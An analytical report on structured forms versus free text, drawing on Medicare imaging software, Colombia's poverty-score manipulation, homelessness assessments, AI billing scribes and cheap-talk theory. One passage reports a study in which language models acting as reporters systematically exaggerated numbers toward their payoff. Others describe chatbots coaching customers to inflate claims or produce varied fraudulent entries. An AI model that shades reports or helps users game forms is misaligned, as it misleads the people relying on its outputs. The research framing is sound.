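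Suppose a share *g* of customers inflate an entry, raising their scores by one point. Because of the missing context, an inflated score is wrong by either 1.3 or 0.7 points, so its average squared error is 1.09. The average squared error is still 0.09 for everyone else, which makes it 0.09 + *g* across all customers. The template loses its advantage when this average reaches 0.16, at *g* = 7%.

The example assumes that nobody games the free text, that the missing context is no different for customers who inflate an entry, and that all other errors are the same in both formats. It also assumes that the system takes entries at face value. If the system subtracted the average inflation from every score, the threshold would rise only to about 7.6%, and honest customers would be marked down.

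The threshold depends heavily on how many points an inflated entry adds. If it adds half a point, the template stays more accurate than free text until 28% of customers inflate their entries. If it adds two points, the template loses that advantage when fewer than 2% do. If customers also game their letters, the comparison depends on the difference between the two rates. For example, if 20% of customers inflate by one point on the form and 15% do so in letters, the template still has a slightly lower error than free text (0.29 versus 0.31).

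### Cases that match no category

Medicine has large-scale evidence on how often real cases fail to fit a list, though it comes from rule-based software rather than language models. In the Medicare Imaging Demonstration, a two-year project that began in October 2011, US clinicians had to consult a program before ordering any of 12 common scans for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. They entered the reason for the scan, and the program rated the order against guidelines from medical societies.

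In a scheme evaluated by RAND, 3,340 clinicians placed 117,348 orders, and the decision support program couldn't rate most of them, according to RAND's summary, *Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools Leads to Small Reduction* (2015). *Improved Appropriateness of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging After Implementation of Clinical Decision Support*, by Chepelev, Wang and colleagues, puts the share that matched no structured scenario at up to 66.5%.

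The organisers had expected the programs to rate a far larger share of orders than they did. *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) compared the share a contractor had predicted the programs could rate with the share they did rate. For the first six months, the programs rated orders without showing clinicians the ratings. Clinicians saw the ratings for the following 18 months.

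| Scan | Predicted | Rated, first 6 months | Rated, next 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart perfusion scan | 89% | 66.3% | 62.8% |
| MRI, lower spine | 84% | 53.5% | 39.0% |
| MRI, shoulder | 73% | 54.9% | 50.4% |
| CT, chest | 66% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| CT, brain | 64% | 43.6% | 37.7% |
| CT, abdomen | 58% | 10.9% | 17.2% |

The overall rated share fell from 37.3% to 34.5%, although the evaluators had expected it to rise as clinicians got used to the program.

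An unrated order doesn't always mean that the form lost information. The *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Evaluation Report to Congress*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives two explanations for unrated orders: the clinician's reason didn't match the options she had selected, or no guideline existed for her patient's situation. Better fields would fix only the first problem.

The form probably did matter, though. All the participating groups of practices used the same guidelines but chose their own software, and in the later period the rated share ranged from 18.6% in one group to 69.8% in another. Differences in medical specialty may explain part of that range. Timbie and colleagues couldn't separate the causes because they had no access to the rules that matched orders to guidelines. They suggest that some patients had several illnesses, that some clinicians ordered two scans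 together, and that others saved time by choosing "other reason".

Physicians also reported that ordering a scan took longer with the form, 7.2 minutes during the demonstration compared with 3.9 before it. They were especially frustrated when they had entered everything and the program found no guideline that covered the order.

A high unrated share also makes the results hard to interpret. Among rated orders, the share rated appropriate under the guidelines rose by about 7 percentage points once clinicians saw the ratings. But CMS warns that this may not be a real improvement, because the set of rated orders also changed. Suppose the program rates 40 of 100 orders and finds 30 appropriate, or 75%. Later it rates only 30 of 100 and finds 24 appropriate, or 80%. The percentage rises even though the program finds fewer appropriate orders. A bank could make the same mistake if it measured its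 accuracy only on disputes that fit a claim type.

### Making people choose from the list

One remedy is to ban free text. Aurora Health Care, a Wisconsin health system, did this before a randomised trial of similar software. Clinicians had to select a scan, then a reason from that scan's list. The program combined these with the patient's age and sex to score the order from 1 to 9. Fewer than a quarter of expensive scans went unscored, compared with about two thirds in the Medicare demonstration.

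Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, randomly assigned half of 3,511 clinicians to see an alert when they ordered a scan that scored below 7 and had a better-scoring alternative. Over a year, these clinicians placed on average 1.1 (about 6%) fewer such orders each than the others, who averaged 17. The total number of expensive scans didn't change detectably, partly because the alerts often recommended another expensive scan.

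The trial measured the effect of the alerts. Because both groups had to use the same list of reasons, it can't show whether the list improved or worsened anyone's decisions, though people sometimes treat it as evidence about structured ordering.

A higher match rate also doesn't prove that the entries are accurate. At Aurora, a CT scan of the head scored 3 if the reason was "headache" and 9 if it was "thunderclap headache", which is sudden and severe. A clinician whose patient had something in between had to pick one, and the score depended on her choice. Doyle and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups in the reasons clinicians chose, so the alerts don't seem to have changed how clinicians described their patients. They call this check limited, and it couldn't reveal wrong entries that were equally common in both groups.

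Later systems have had mixed success at matching cases to criteria. Chepelev and colleagues found that only 14.5% of 12.2 million US requests from 2017 to 2019 matched no criteria. *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* (Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues, 2025) describes MIDAS, a German trial that used a catalogue of more than 15,000 options. Three hospitals required clinicians to choose from lists, but 48% of their nearly 129,000 requests still got no score. Some of these requests were for routine checks after operations, which the hospitals had added to the menu themselves because the catalogue lacked them.

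A fourth hospital let clinicians type their own reason if no suggestion suited them. The program scored only 15.8% of 42,855 requests there, and the researchers removed the hospital from the trial after training failed to help. According to *Beyond Imaging Overuse*, a review, MIDAS had no significant effect on inappropriate requests.

Even a very long list can miss common situations, and allowing free text as a fallback may lead people to stop using the list.

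### Wrong entries made in good faith

To study what people do when they have to complete a form that doesn't fit, Zaheri and colleagues watched 15 people enter data into three simple programs, for exam grades, new employees and conference registrations. Along with ordinary records, each person received 45 that were designed not to fit, for a total of 675 such records across the group. For example, one student had a grade of 105 on a scale that stopped at 100, and one employee had three phone numbers for a single box.

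Participants left the awkward information out without trying to deal with it in only 22 of the 675 records. In the other 653 they used 898 workarounds, often several in one record. The researchers sorted these into four kinds.

| Workaround | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Changing the data to fit | choosing vegetarian pasta for someone who had asked for pasta with meat |
| Using a field for another purpose | ticking "fan" to record air conditioning |
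| Explaining in a comment box | describing the problem in the general feedback box |
| Leaving something out | entering only the first of three phone numbers |

Changing the data and repurposing fields were the most common workarounds. They usually kept more of the original meaning than a comment alone, at least for a reader who could work out what the person had done. But some of these entries are false if read literally. To record dietary needs, for example, participants ticked "allergic" for people whose records mentioned no allergy, and a cook who saw the tick would have no reason to doubt it.

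The participants made all the distortions in good faith. The researchers asked them to enter the data and didn't mention workarounds, and nobody gained anything from a particular entry. If the bank finds that a customer chose "goods not delivered as agreed" for a parcel that did arrive, it can't conclude that she was lying, because she may have been looking for the closest option to a problem that the list doesn't mention.

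Participants lost more information with menus and tick-boxes than with sliders and date pickers, but they sometimes lost it with open text boxes too. The box for phone numbers had room for several, but people tended to enter only one because there was only one box. A free-text field therefore doesn't guarantee that a customer will add a missing fact, unless the form includes an instruction to do so.

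In 88% of cases, a participant using one program handled every misfit of the same kind with the same type of workaround. This consistency makes wrong entries harder to detect. If a bank employee always records a lent card as "in the customer's possession: no", the entries form a regular pattern that looks like a fact about customers.

These honest errors also mean that less gaming is needed to cancel a template's advantage. In the squared-error example, the 0.09 covers facts that have no field and assumes that customers fill in the existing fields correctly. If 3% of honest customers choose an ill-fitting entry that moves their score by a full point in either direction, the template's error rises to 0.12. The template then loses its advantage when 4% of customers inflate an entry, instead of 7%.

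The experiment can't show how often forms fail to fit in practice, because the researchers chose how many misfits to include. Most participants also had a background in computer science and may have been unusually willing to invent a code for something the form couldn't record.

### Structure and expressiveness

Doctors have argued for years about this trade-off in patient records, which hospitals want in fields so that software can search and count them, but which clinicians want to write in their own words. Rosenbloom and colleagues used the term "expressivity" for what a narrative note provides, and recommended letting clinicians choose how to document a case based on their workflow and what the note must contain. Narrative remains common, and Roberts (2017), in *Language, Structure, and Reuse in the Electronic Health Record*, estimates that free text holds up to 70% of the information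 in electronic records.

*Quality of outpatient clinical notes*, a study of what clinicians and others think makes a good note, found that participants valued "continuity of story", which meant connecting the different parts of a patient's history and care. A set of fields can contain every fact, even the unusual ones, and still lose the connections between them.

Suppose a customer returned a jacket because the shop had promised a refund, and disputed the charge only when the refund never came. A template could record the return, her contact with the shop and the amount. But unless a field links the return to that contact, the template wouldn't show that she gave up the jacket because of the promise, which is the strongest part of her case.

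Some evidence also favours structure. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* compared outpatient notes from several hospitals before and after they introduced structured recording. Quality scores rose by 20%, and 8 of the 11 scored elements improved significantly. The notes were longer but more concise. The researchers suggest that clinicians forget fewer items when the screen lists them, as probably happened with the form in Leeds.

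These findings are compatible because scoring a note element by element detects missing items well but is less likely to detect a fragmented account. The comparison was also retrospective, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the result. A more complete record is useful only if people believe it. In *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text to Structured*, physicians distrusted some of the standardised data in their system, such as patients' problem lists, possibly because colleagues had rushed through the fields.

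A field is also designed for a particular purpose and may not suit later uses. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) describes work with seven cancer research teams that wanted to use language models to turn patients' notes into fields. The teams strongly preferred fields for their statistical analyses, but the existing ones were too sparse or served other purposes. When the clinicians tried to create new ones, they ran into obstacles in 12 of 14 tasks. To record whether a cancer had come back, for example, they had to combine pathology and radiology reports and resolve conflicting answers. A yes/no field for recurrence hides the judgement needed to fill it in.

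This matters for a bank that keeps only the completed template. The template's six fields may be enough to decide the refund, but they would be little use to an employee who later wants to know whether a relative was pressuring the customer.

### Whose cases fit worst?

Designers usually build categories around common cases, so people with unusual or complicated cases are likely to lose the most. The imaging studies support this indirectly. In the Medicare demonstration, scans of the chest and of the abdomen and pelvis were among the least likely to get a rating. Cancer specialists ordered a disproportionate share of these scans, often repeatedly for the same patient to monitor the disease. If a patient's first order didn't fit the categories, later ones probably didn't either, so the failures may have been concentrated among the same patients.

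The German catalogue had a similar gap. It covered the diagnosis of cancer, but at first it lacked scores for determining how far the disease had spread, for monitoring treatment and for follow-up. A patient's case could therefore fit the system during diagnosis but not afterwards. A group of local experts had to write the missing scores.

Average error can hide this concentration. In the squared-error example, the template's loss was 0.09 because it left out context worth 0.3 points for every customer. The average would also be 0.09 if the template lost nothing for 91% of customers and was wrong by a full point for the other 9%.

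| | Error with free text | Error with the template |
|---|---|---|
| 91% of customers, whose cases fit | 0.16 | 0 |
| 9% of customers, whose cases don't fit | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The template lowers the average error but makes the error for the 9% more than six times as large. At a bank, the 9% might be customers who share an account with a former partner, or who rely on a carer to shop for them. "Card in the customer's possession" and "charge not made by the customer" don't have simple answers for these customers. A bank that checks only its average error would adopt the template and might not notice the larger error for this group.

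The Medicare programs at least alerted clinicians when an order didn't match. A language model can produce a recommendation from any six entries, including some a customer chose only because no option fit better. Her record would then look as complete as everyone else's, and the bank's staff would have no sign that it left out the fact that mattered.

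## How do people game a structured template?

A customer may enter a wrong answer because she is honestly trying to fit her case to the form or because she wants a refund, and the two records can be identical. A template makes gaming easier in one respect, because it shows her every permitted answer and she only has to work out which ones lead to a refund. If she were writing a letter, she would have to guess what would sway the system.

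### Six routes

The table shows six ways of gaming a template in card disputes like the $480 one. In these examples, the bank pays claims under $500 without review and has added an "unknown" option and a text box next to "other".

| Route | In a card dispute | Does it need a false entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating a category | The customer has only an irrelevant receipt and enters "document" under evidence | no, if any document qualifies |
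| Landing just past a threshold | She has a $520 complaint but disputes only $480 of it | no |
| Choosing a neighbouring category that passes | She regrets buying a $480 coat and enters "goods not delivered as agreed" | yes |
| Re-entering the case until the advice changes | After a refusal she changes "none" under evidence to "document", then to "police report" | usually |
| Leaving a damaging field at "unknown" | Her nephew had the card that day, and she enters "unknown" for whether she had it | yes, because she knows |
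| Moving persuasion into the "other" box | She picks "other" and pastes her angry letter into the text box | no |

Three of these routes work without a false entry, so a warning about the penalties for lying wouldn't close them.

Re-entering a case is easier with a template than with a letter, because a customer who gets instant answers could try all 96 records that the original template allows for a given charge. Resubmitting the same entries can also work if the system's advice varies from run to run. If it recommends a refund in 20% of runs on a borderline case, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

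### Customers, professionals and the bank itself

The applicant has the most to gain, but she usually fills in the form once and doesn't know how the system weighs her answers. A professional who fills it in for other people sees hundreds of cases and learns which entries lead to a favorable decision. The professional may gain money from the result or just want to help.

The organisation that designed the form can bias the results in its favour without altering any records. If the bank pays for refunds, it gains from an evidence field that defaults to "none", or from a list of claim types that omits a common ground for a refund. Because the bias is in the form, an auditor who compares customers' entries with the facts would find nothing wrong.

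Organisations can also design their screens to prompt for entries that bring in more money. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, note that hospitals have long used reminders in their record software to get clinicians to add diagnoses that count towards these payments. Such a reminder may help a busy doctor record a real illness they had forgotten. But if the software only prompts for additions, most of the remaining errors will overstate how ill patients are.

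The health group Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of fraudulent coding, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia's poverty score, which involved no AI, shows what can happen when the people who process a form learn its formula. In the 1990s the government began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100, using a questionnaire about their housing, utilities, education, household members and income. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran the interviews and processed the answers.

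Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. If the answers were honest, about as many people should score just above the eligibility cutoff of 47 as just below it, and at first there was no clear difference. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, the number of people dropped sharply from just below the cutoff to just above it, and this drop grew over the following years.

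The share of interviews in poorer neighbourhoods stayed about the same, which is evidence against the explanation that municipalities had become better at finding poor families. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained from a low score, also showed no drop at 47.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out at which stage the cheating happened. Most of the results matched the recorded scores, so in most municipalities nobody had typed a lower score over the real one. Somebody had changed the answers instead, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the cheating.

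The researchers then looked for families in the same municipality and month whose scores matched on all four parts. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods had interviews on a single day, and all scored 31. Their answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and they had the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person.

Across the country, the researchers flagged about 415,000 people in the places and months with the most repetition. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The 415,000 isn't a count of cheats, because the method flags everyone above a fixed point in a ranking, whether or not anybody cheated, and poor families may have similar homes. The method also misses officials who varied the answers.

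Some households seem to have gamed the questionnaire themselves. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions, and of families who borrowed and lent children. But the statistics mainly point to local politicians, who could win votes by getting more people into the programme. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. There is also suggestive evidence that it was smaller where more people read newspapers and where more community organisations could monitor officials.

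Politicians had also used the questionnaire before they knew the formula. Many people at the time believed that having an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews jumped around elections, especially in 1997. Officials only had to choose when to hold the interviews, which didn't require any false answers.

A bank that pays claims under $500 without review could look for a similar pile-up of claims at $490, but it shouldn't rely on that check alone. The 45,000 people who scored 31 were far below the threshold, and a group of fraudsters who always claimed $310 would be just as hard to spot with this check.

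### Altered answers or an unreliable form?

A form can also give wrong results without anybody gaming it. The VI-SPDAT is a questionnaire that many homelessness services in the US and Canada have used to decide who should get scarce housing first. It asks about health, housing history and use of emergency services, and adds up the answers into a score without using AI.

*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined the records of 1,495 people who answered the questionnaire between 2014 and 2016. It found problems with the consistency of the scores and with what they measured. The total score didn't significantly predict who would return to homeless services, but the type of housing did.

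The study contains no evidence that staff had coached their clients. Scores can also be inconsistent because a question is ambiguous, the interviewer had little training, or the client didn't trust her. The prediction test could also have missed a real link between the score and the risk. If people with high scores got the most support, that support may have kept them from returning.

Interviews with staff provide direct evidence of altered answers. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which some workers who disagreed with a client's risk score sometimes assessed her again to justify matching her to a particular service. The interviews show that professionals re-enter answers in this way, but they don't show how often it happens or how much of the inconsistency in the scores comes from it.

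Assessing someone twice isn't always gaming. Moon and colleagues interviewed 31 staff in Toronto's homelessness system, which has its own assessment tool, and watched 21 at work for about 60 hours in total. Workers there keep updating a client's record as the client tells them more. Many homeless people say little at first because services have treated them badly before, so a later set of answers may be more accurate. The stored answers may not show whether a worker asked again because the client had started to talk, which is part of the job, or because the worker disliked the score, which is gaming.

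### Software that fills in the form

In Colombia, large-scale cheating required officials who knew the formula and clerks who entered thousands of answers. AI can supply much of that knowledge and labour.

US medical billing provides some evidence of the effects of a structured template, because billing codes are categorical fields. For an office visit, the doctor bills at one of up to five levels and is paid more for higher ones. For a hospital stay, insurers usually pay according to the type of admission, and pay more if the record lists complications.

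AI scribes listen to doctor-patient conversations and draft the medical notes. Other tools search the notes and test results and suggest billing codes. The share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, according to American Medical Association surveys cited by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

Insurers and healthcare providers in one working group agreed that coding intensity (how serious or complex the billed codes are) has increased, Axios reported. They disagree about why, and everyone in the dispute has money at stake. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers put the extra cost at about $942 million over two years, while the companies that sell the tools say they are correcting years of incomplete records. The hospitals' trade association,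 AHA, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and points to an ageing patient population.

### Fuller records or inflated ones?

A tool raises the bill both when it adds a true fact that the doctor would have left out and when it overstates the patient's condition, so we can't tell from a rise in billing alone which one happened.

Dai and colleagues cite a Texas cancer practice where AI scribes increased recorded diagnoses from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. The extra diagnoses may all be real, because busy doctors often leave out long-standing illnesses. To find out, someone would have to compare the diagnoses with the patients' actual conditions.

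*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) made a rough comparison of this kind for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. It looked at mothers whose hospital recorded anaemia from blood loss, a complication that can raise the payment, and at how many mothers received a blood transfusion. It grouped hospitals by how fast their recording of the diagnosis had grown.

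| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia, hospitals with fast growth | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, hospitals with fast growth | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the hospitals with fast growth, anaemia diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by about half. The insurers' analysts take this as a sign that coding changed more than patients' conditions did. That is plausible, but better recording of mild cases would produce the same pattern, because mild anaemia may not need a transfusion.

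The fast-growing hospitals also started far below the others. If their patients were similar, the rise from 4.0% to 8.2%, about half of the total increase, would only have brought them level with the others. Catching up can't explain the rest unless the other hospitals were still missing many cases.

An audit of one hospital system gives stronger evidence of inflation. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of its maternity admissions with this diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5%. An insurer had its own obstetrician review a set of these cases, and fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If the reviewed cases were typical, fewer than 5% of the system's maternity patients had the condition. But this system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result because it pays the system's bills.

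Neither comparison shows that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues didn't separate hospitals that used the tools from those that didn't, and relied instead on evidence that coding rose as the tools spread. They also cite research that found the same kind of increase from 2012 to 2019, when people still did most of the coding.

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (2026), Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues compared changes in billing between 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe and a comparison group of 867 who didn't, all at the University of California San Francisco's health system. They measured billing in relative value units, the points that determine US doctors' fees.

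Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week and billed only 0.04 more units per visit. If an average visit is worth two units, the extra visits account for 1.6 of the 1.81 units. On that assumption, most of the extra money came from seeing more patients, and fuller notes or inflated codes could explain only a little of it.

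The physicians chose whether to use the scribe, so other differences between the groups may have affected the result. The sums may also be larger in hospitals. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Holmgren attributes the modest figure to the office setting, since large health systems make most of their money elsewhere.

Insurers rejected claims from the two groups equally often. However, an insurer typically checks a code against the doctor's note, which the scribe drafted, and agreement between an entry and its supporting evidence proves little when the same tool produced both. Checking the code against the recording of the visit would be better.

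Trilliant Health found much larger increases in six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. But the analysis had no comparison group and began years before AI scribes were common, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. Trilliant Health's earlier figures show a similar trend in US physicians' offices generally, where the share of visits billed at one of the higher levels rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

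Hospitals can inflate billing codes without conspiring, because they all face the same price list and can buy software that looks for the better-paid code. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation because it would need a conspiracy among tool makers or among doctors at unrelated health systems, which might be true of deliberate fraud on that scale.

One way to tell complete recording from selective recording would be to count the entries that don't affect payment. Suppose that with a scribe tool, the number of recorded diagnoses that raise the bill goes up by 30%. If diagnoses that don't affect the bill also go up by about 30%, the tool is probably just recording more of what is said. If they don't go up at all, somebody has set up the tool to favor diagnoses that raise the bill. Every entry may still be true in that case, but the record makes patients look sicker than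 an even-handed one would.

Insurers have started to respond. According to Dai and colleagues, Cigna began in October 2025 to automatically reduce many claims for the top two levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. A doctor who bills honestly but writes short notes may lose money under this rule, while a doctor with an AI scribe has the long notes needed to avoid the reduction. Dai and colleagues also expect insurers to lower their basic rates as coding rises. This would leave late adopters worse off than if nobody had bought the tools, so a doctor may need the software just to maintain her income.

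### A customer with a chatbot

A chatbot could help a bank customer fill in a form, much as billing software helps a hospital. Suppose the customer in the $480 case uses one. It asks whether she can prove where she was that day, and she remembers the boarding pass, which she would otherwise have left out, so her record is more complete. But the chatbot could also inflate her record by telling her that any receipt counts as a "document", or advise her to answer "unknown" about the card because "no" might count against her.

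The bank sees only the finished entries, and each piece of this advice makes them stronger. If the share of customers with documents rises, the bank can't conclude that more customers are lying or that more are telling it everything.

At present, a customer who has worked in a bank knows what the claim types mean, while one who hasn't may choose the wrong type. A chatbot could give both customers the same knowledge, but it would also give it to fraudsters, who until now have had to learn from repeated attempts or from each other.

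Merchants may be the first to game a template, because Visa's tool for drafting their dispute responses also scores their chance of winning. If the score changes while a merchant edits a response, they can try different versions in private and send the bank only the highest-scoring one. A limit on resubmissions wouldn't prevent this, because the merchant submits only once.

Chatbots could also make cheating harder to detect. Camacho and Conover found suspicious records by looking for identical answers. If thousands of honest customers take advice from the same few chatbots, their answers may become alike. A fraudster can also avoid identical answers by asking a model for a hundred plausible variations.

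### When gaming corrects the form

A person who games a form may be right about the case. The customer who returned her jacket and never got the promised refund has a good claim, but the only claim type in the template that fits it is "other". Suppose the bank employee who takes her call knows that the system nearly always recommends refusing "other" claims, and so enters "goods not delivered as agreed" instead. The employee knows this is untrue and chose it for the recommendation it would produce, but the customer gets money that the shop owes her.

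The homelessness workers who reassessed their clients could make a stronger argument. The VI-SPDAT relies on what people say about themselves, and Moon and colleagues cite researchers who warn that very vulnerable people can't always speak up for themselves. A client may deny that she is ill because she is ashamed or too ill to know it. A worker who has known her for months has information that isn't reflected in the score. If the worker enters the client's answers exactly as given, the form will be wrong about what she needs.

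But a flat that goes to one client can't go to another, whose worker may have followed the rules. The outcome then depends on whether a client's worker is willing to bend them. The worker's sympathy may also depend on how well the client tells their story, which would bring back the effect of wording.

Almost anyone who games a form can claim to be correcting it. If workers are correcting a bad form, their changes should follow the needs of the people concerned, and a second worker who knows the client should usually agree with them. A Colombian official could have rightly said that a family with a score of 48 is hardly richer than one with 46, but two facts are evidence against that defence. The drop at the threshold was larger where elections were closer, which has nothing to do with how poor a family is, and 45,000 cases were given the same answers, which would not happen if officials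 were correcting each case individually.

Even a justified correction leaves a false record. Moon and colleagues warn that workers' efforts to help clients can make their data harder to use for building AI models. The bank's files now record the jacket as a failed delivery, and a model trained on them would learn something untrue about deliveries. The bank's managers would also see few refund disputes under "other", so they would have no reason to add a claim type for refunds that never arrive.

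## What does theory say about fields that cannot be checked?

Some entries in a template, such as whether a customer's card stayed in her purse, have only the customer's word to support them. Economists have studied such reports since the early 1980s, and most of their results come from mathematics rather than data. Their conclusions depend mainly on how far the reporter's interests differ from the reader's and on what she stands to lose by making a false report.

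### How many categories can an unchecked field support?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a reporter who knows something, a reader who doesn't, and a decision that affects them both. For example, suppose a patient fills in a form to get an appointment. The urgency of her case is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The clinic wants to treat each case as exactly as urgent as it is. The patient wants hers treated as more urgent by an amount *b*, but no more than that, because she doesn't want to be sent to an emergency department overnight for a minor illness. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the decision it wanted.

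Precise numbers are unreliable in a field that cannot be checked. If *b* is 0.1 and the clinic believes what it reads, a patient at 0.5 writes 0.6. Once the clinic learns to subtract 0.1, she writes 0.7, and so on.

Broad categories can work because they make even the smallest possible exaggeration a large one. Suppose *b* is still 0.1 and the form has two boxes, for cases below 0.3 and above 0.3. The clinic treats each case as the average for its box, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A patient at 0.25 would like to be treated as 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she honestly ticks the lower box. A patient at 0.3 would like to be treated as 0.4, which is exactly halfway between the two averages, so she doesn't mind which box she ticks. Everyone above 0.3 prefers the upper box, which is the correct one for them.

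The same condition must hold at every boundary. Let a boundary be at *t*, with a category of width *L* below it and one of width *M* above it. The two averages are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *M*/2, and a patient at the boundary wants *t* + *b*. She is indifferent between the two categories if *b* + *L*/2 = *M*/2 − *b*, which gives *M* = *L* + 4*b*. So each category must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width *L*, then *N* categories have a total width of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* categories are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

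| Difference in interests, *b* | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the true urgency and the clinic's reading. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), whose paper is also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, wrote a program to solve such games and got the same boundaries for *b* = 0.05.

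The vagueness does more damage than the bias that causes it. With *b* at 0.01, the clinic's typical error is about six times the exaggeration the patient wanted. The patient loses too. As Crawford (2017) explains in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, both sides would do better on average if the reporter could commit to telling the truth.

The table shows the best case. A form that patients fill in at random and the clinic ignores is also stable, since neither side gains by being the only one to take it seriously. (The original proof contained some errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem was right.)

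### Adding options doesn't add information

A designer might offer more boxes anyway. Suppose the clinic uses three boxes of equal width when *b* is 0.1, and at first reads them as 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Patients between 0.23 and 0.33 gain by ticking the middle box, and those between 0.57 and 0.67 gain by ticking the top one. The clinic notices that each box contains milder cases than its label implies, and reads all three lower. Still more patients then gain by ticking the next box up.

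If the two sides keep adjusting in turn, nobody ticks the lowest box after seven rounds, and the boundary between the other two boxes drifts to 0.3. This leaves the clinic with two categories, which it could have had from the start, and their labels are now wrong.

This calculation assumes that lying carries no penalty, that nobody checks, and that the clinic knows *b*. Uncertainty about *b* can help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes earlier work in which the reader doesn't know how biased the reporter is. Unbiased reporters can then report low values precisely and be believed, because someone who wanted to exaggerate would have picked a higher value.

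### Do people and models report like this?

People are more honest than the theory predicts, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues that Crawford describes, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 5. When the sender wanted the action to be one higher than the number, the theory predicted that her messages would reveal at most whether the number was 1. When she wanted it to be two higher, they should have revealed nothing. In both cases the messages still followed the true number closely, with some exaggeration, and receivers believed them more than they should have. As the theory predicts, though, messages carried less information as the sender's and receiver's interests moved apart.

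Language models playing the reporter exaggerate in a very regular way. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models a number between 0 and 1, told them the payoffs, and asked for a message. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus *b*. On a scale where 1 means the message reveals everything, the models scored 0.82 to 0.96, depending on *b*, while the most informative stable outcome would have scored 0.18 to 0.53.

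The result doesn't show what a chatbot would do for a customer when exaggeration or vagueness would help. The reader in this experiment was a statistical procedure that had already learned how each model reported, and vagueness would have lowered the models' own payoffs. If chatbots filled in forms the way the models reported here, a bank could correct the forms by subtracting the same amount from every entry.

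### When everyone wants the same decision

A refund is a harder case than an appointment because a customer with a false claim wants the $480 just as much as one with a valid claim, whereas the patient wants the clinic to get her case roughly right. If nobody checks and lying has no downside, both customers will give whatever answer leads to a refund. The bank then can't use the field to tell valid claims from false ones, however it divides the field into categories.

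An unchecked field separates valid claims from false ones only when some people would rather not lie. They may fear prosecution, dislike the effort of inventing details, or have a conscience. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory ignores this reluctance and assumes either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) distinguishes a dislike of saying something false from a dislike of leaving somebody with a false belief. If the reporter has only the second, the problem becomes a case of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which *b* is inversely proportional to the strength of that dislike. In the clinic example, doubling a patient's dislike of misleading people would reduce *b* from 0.1 to 0.05, so the form could support three categories instead of two.

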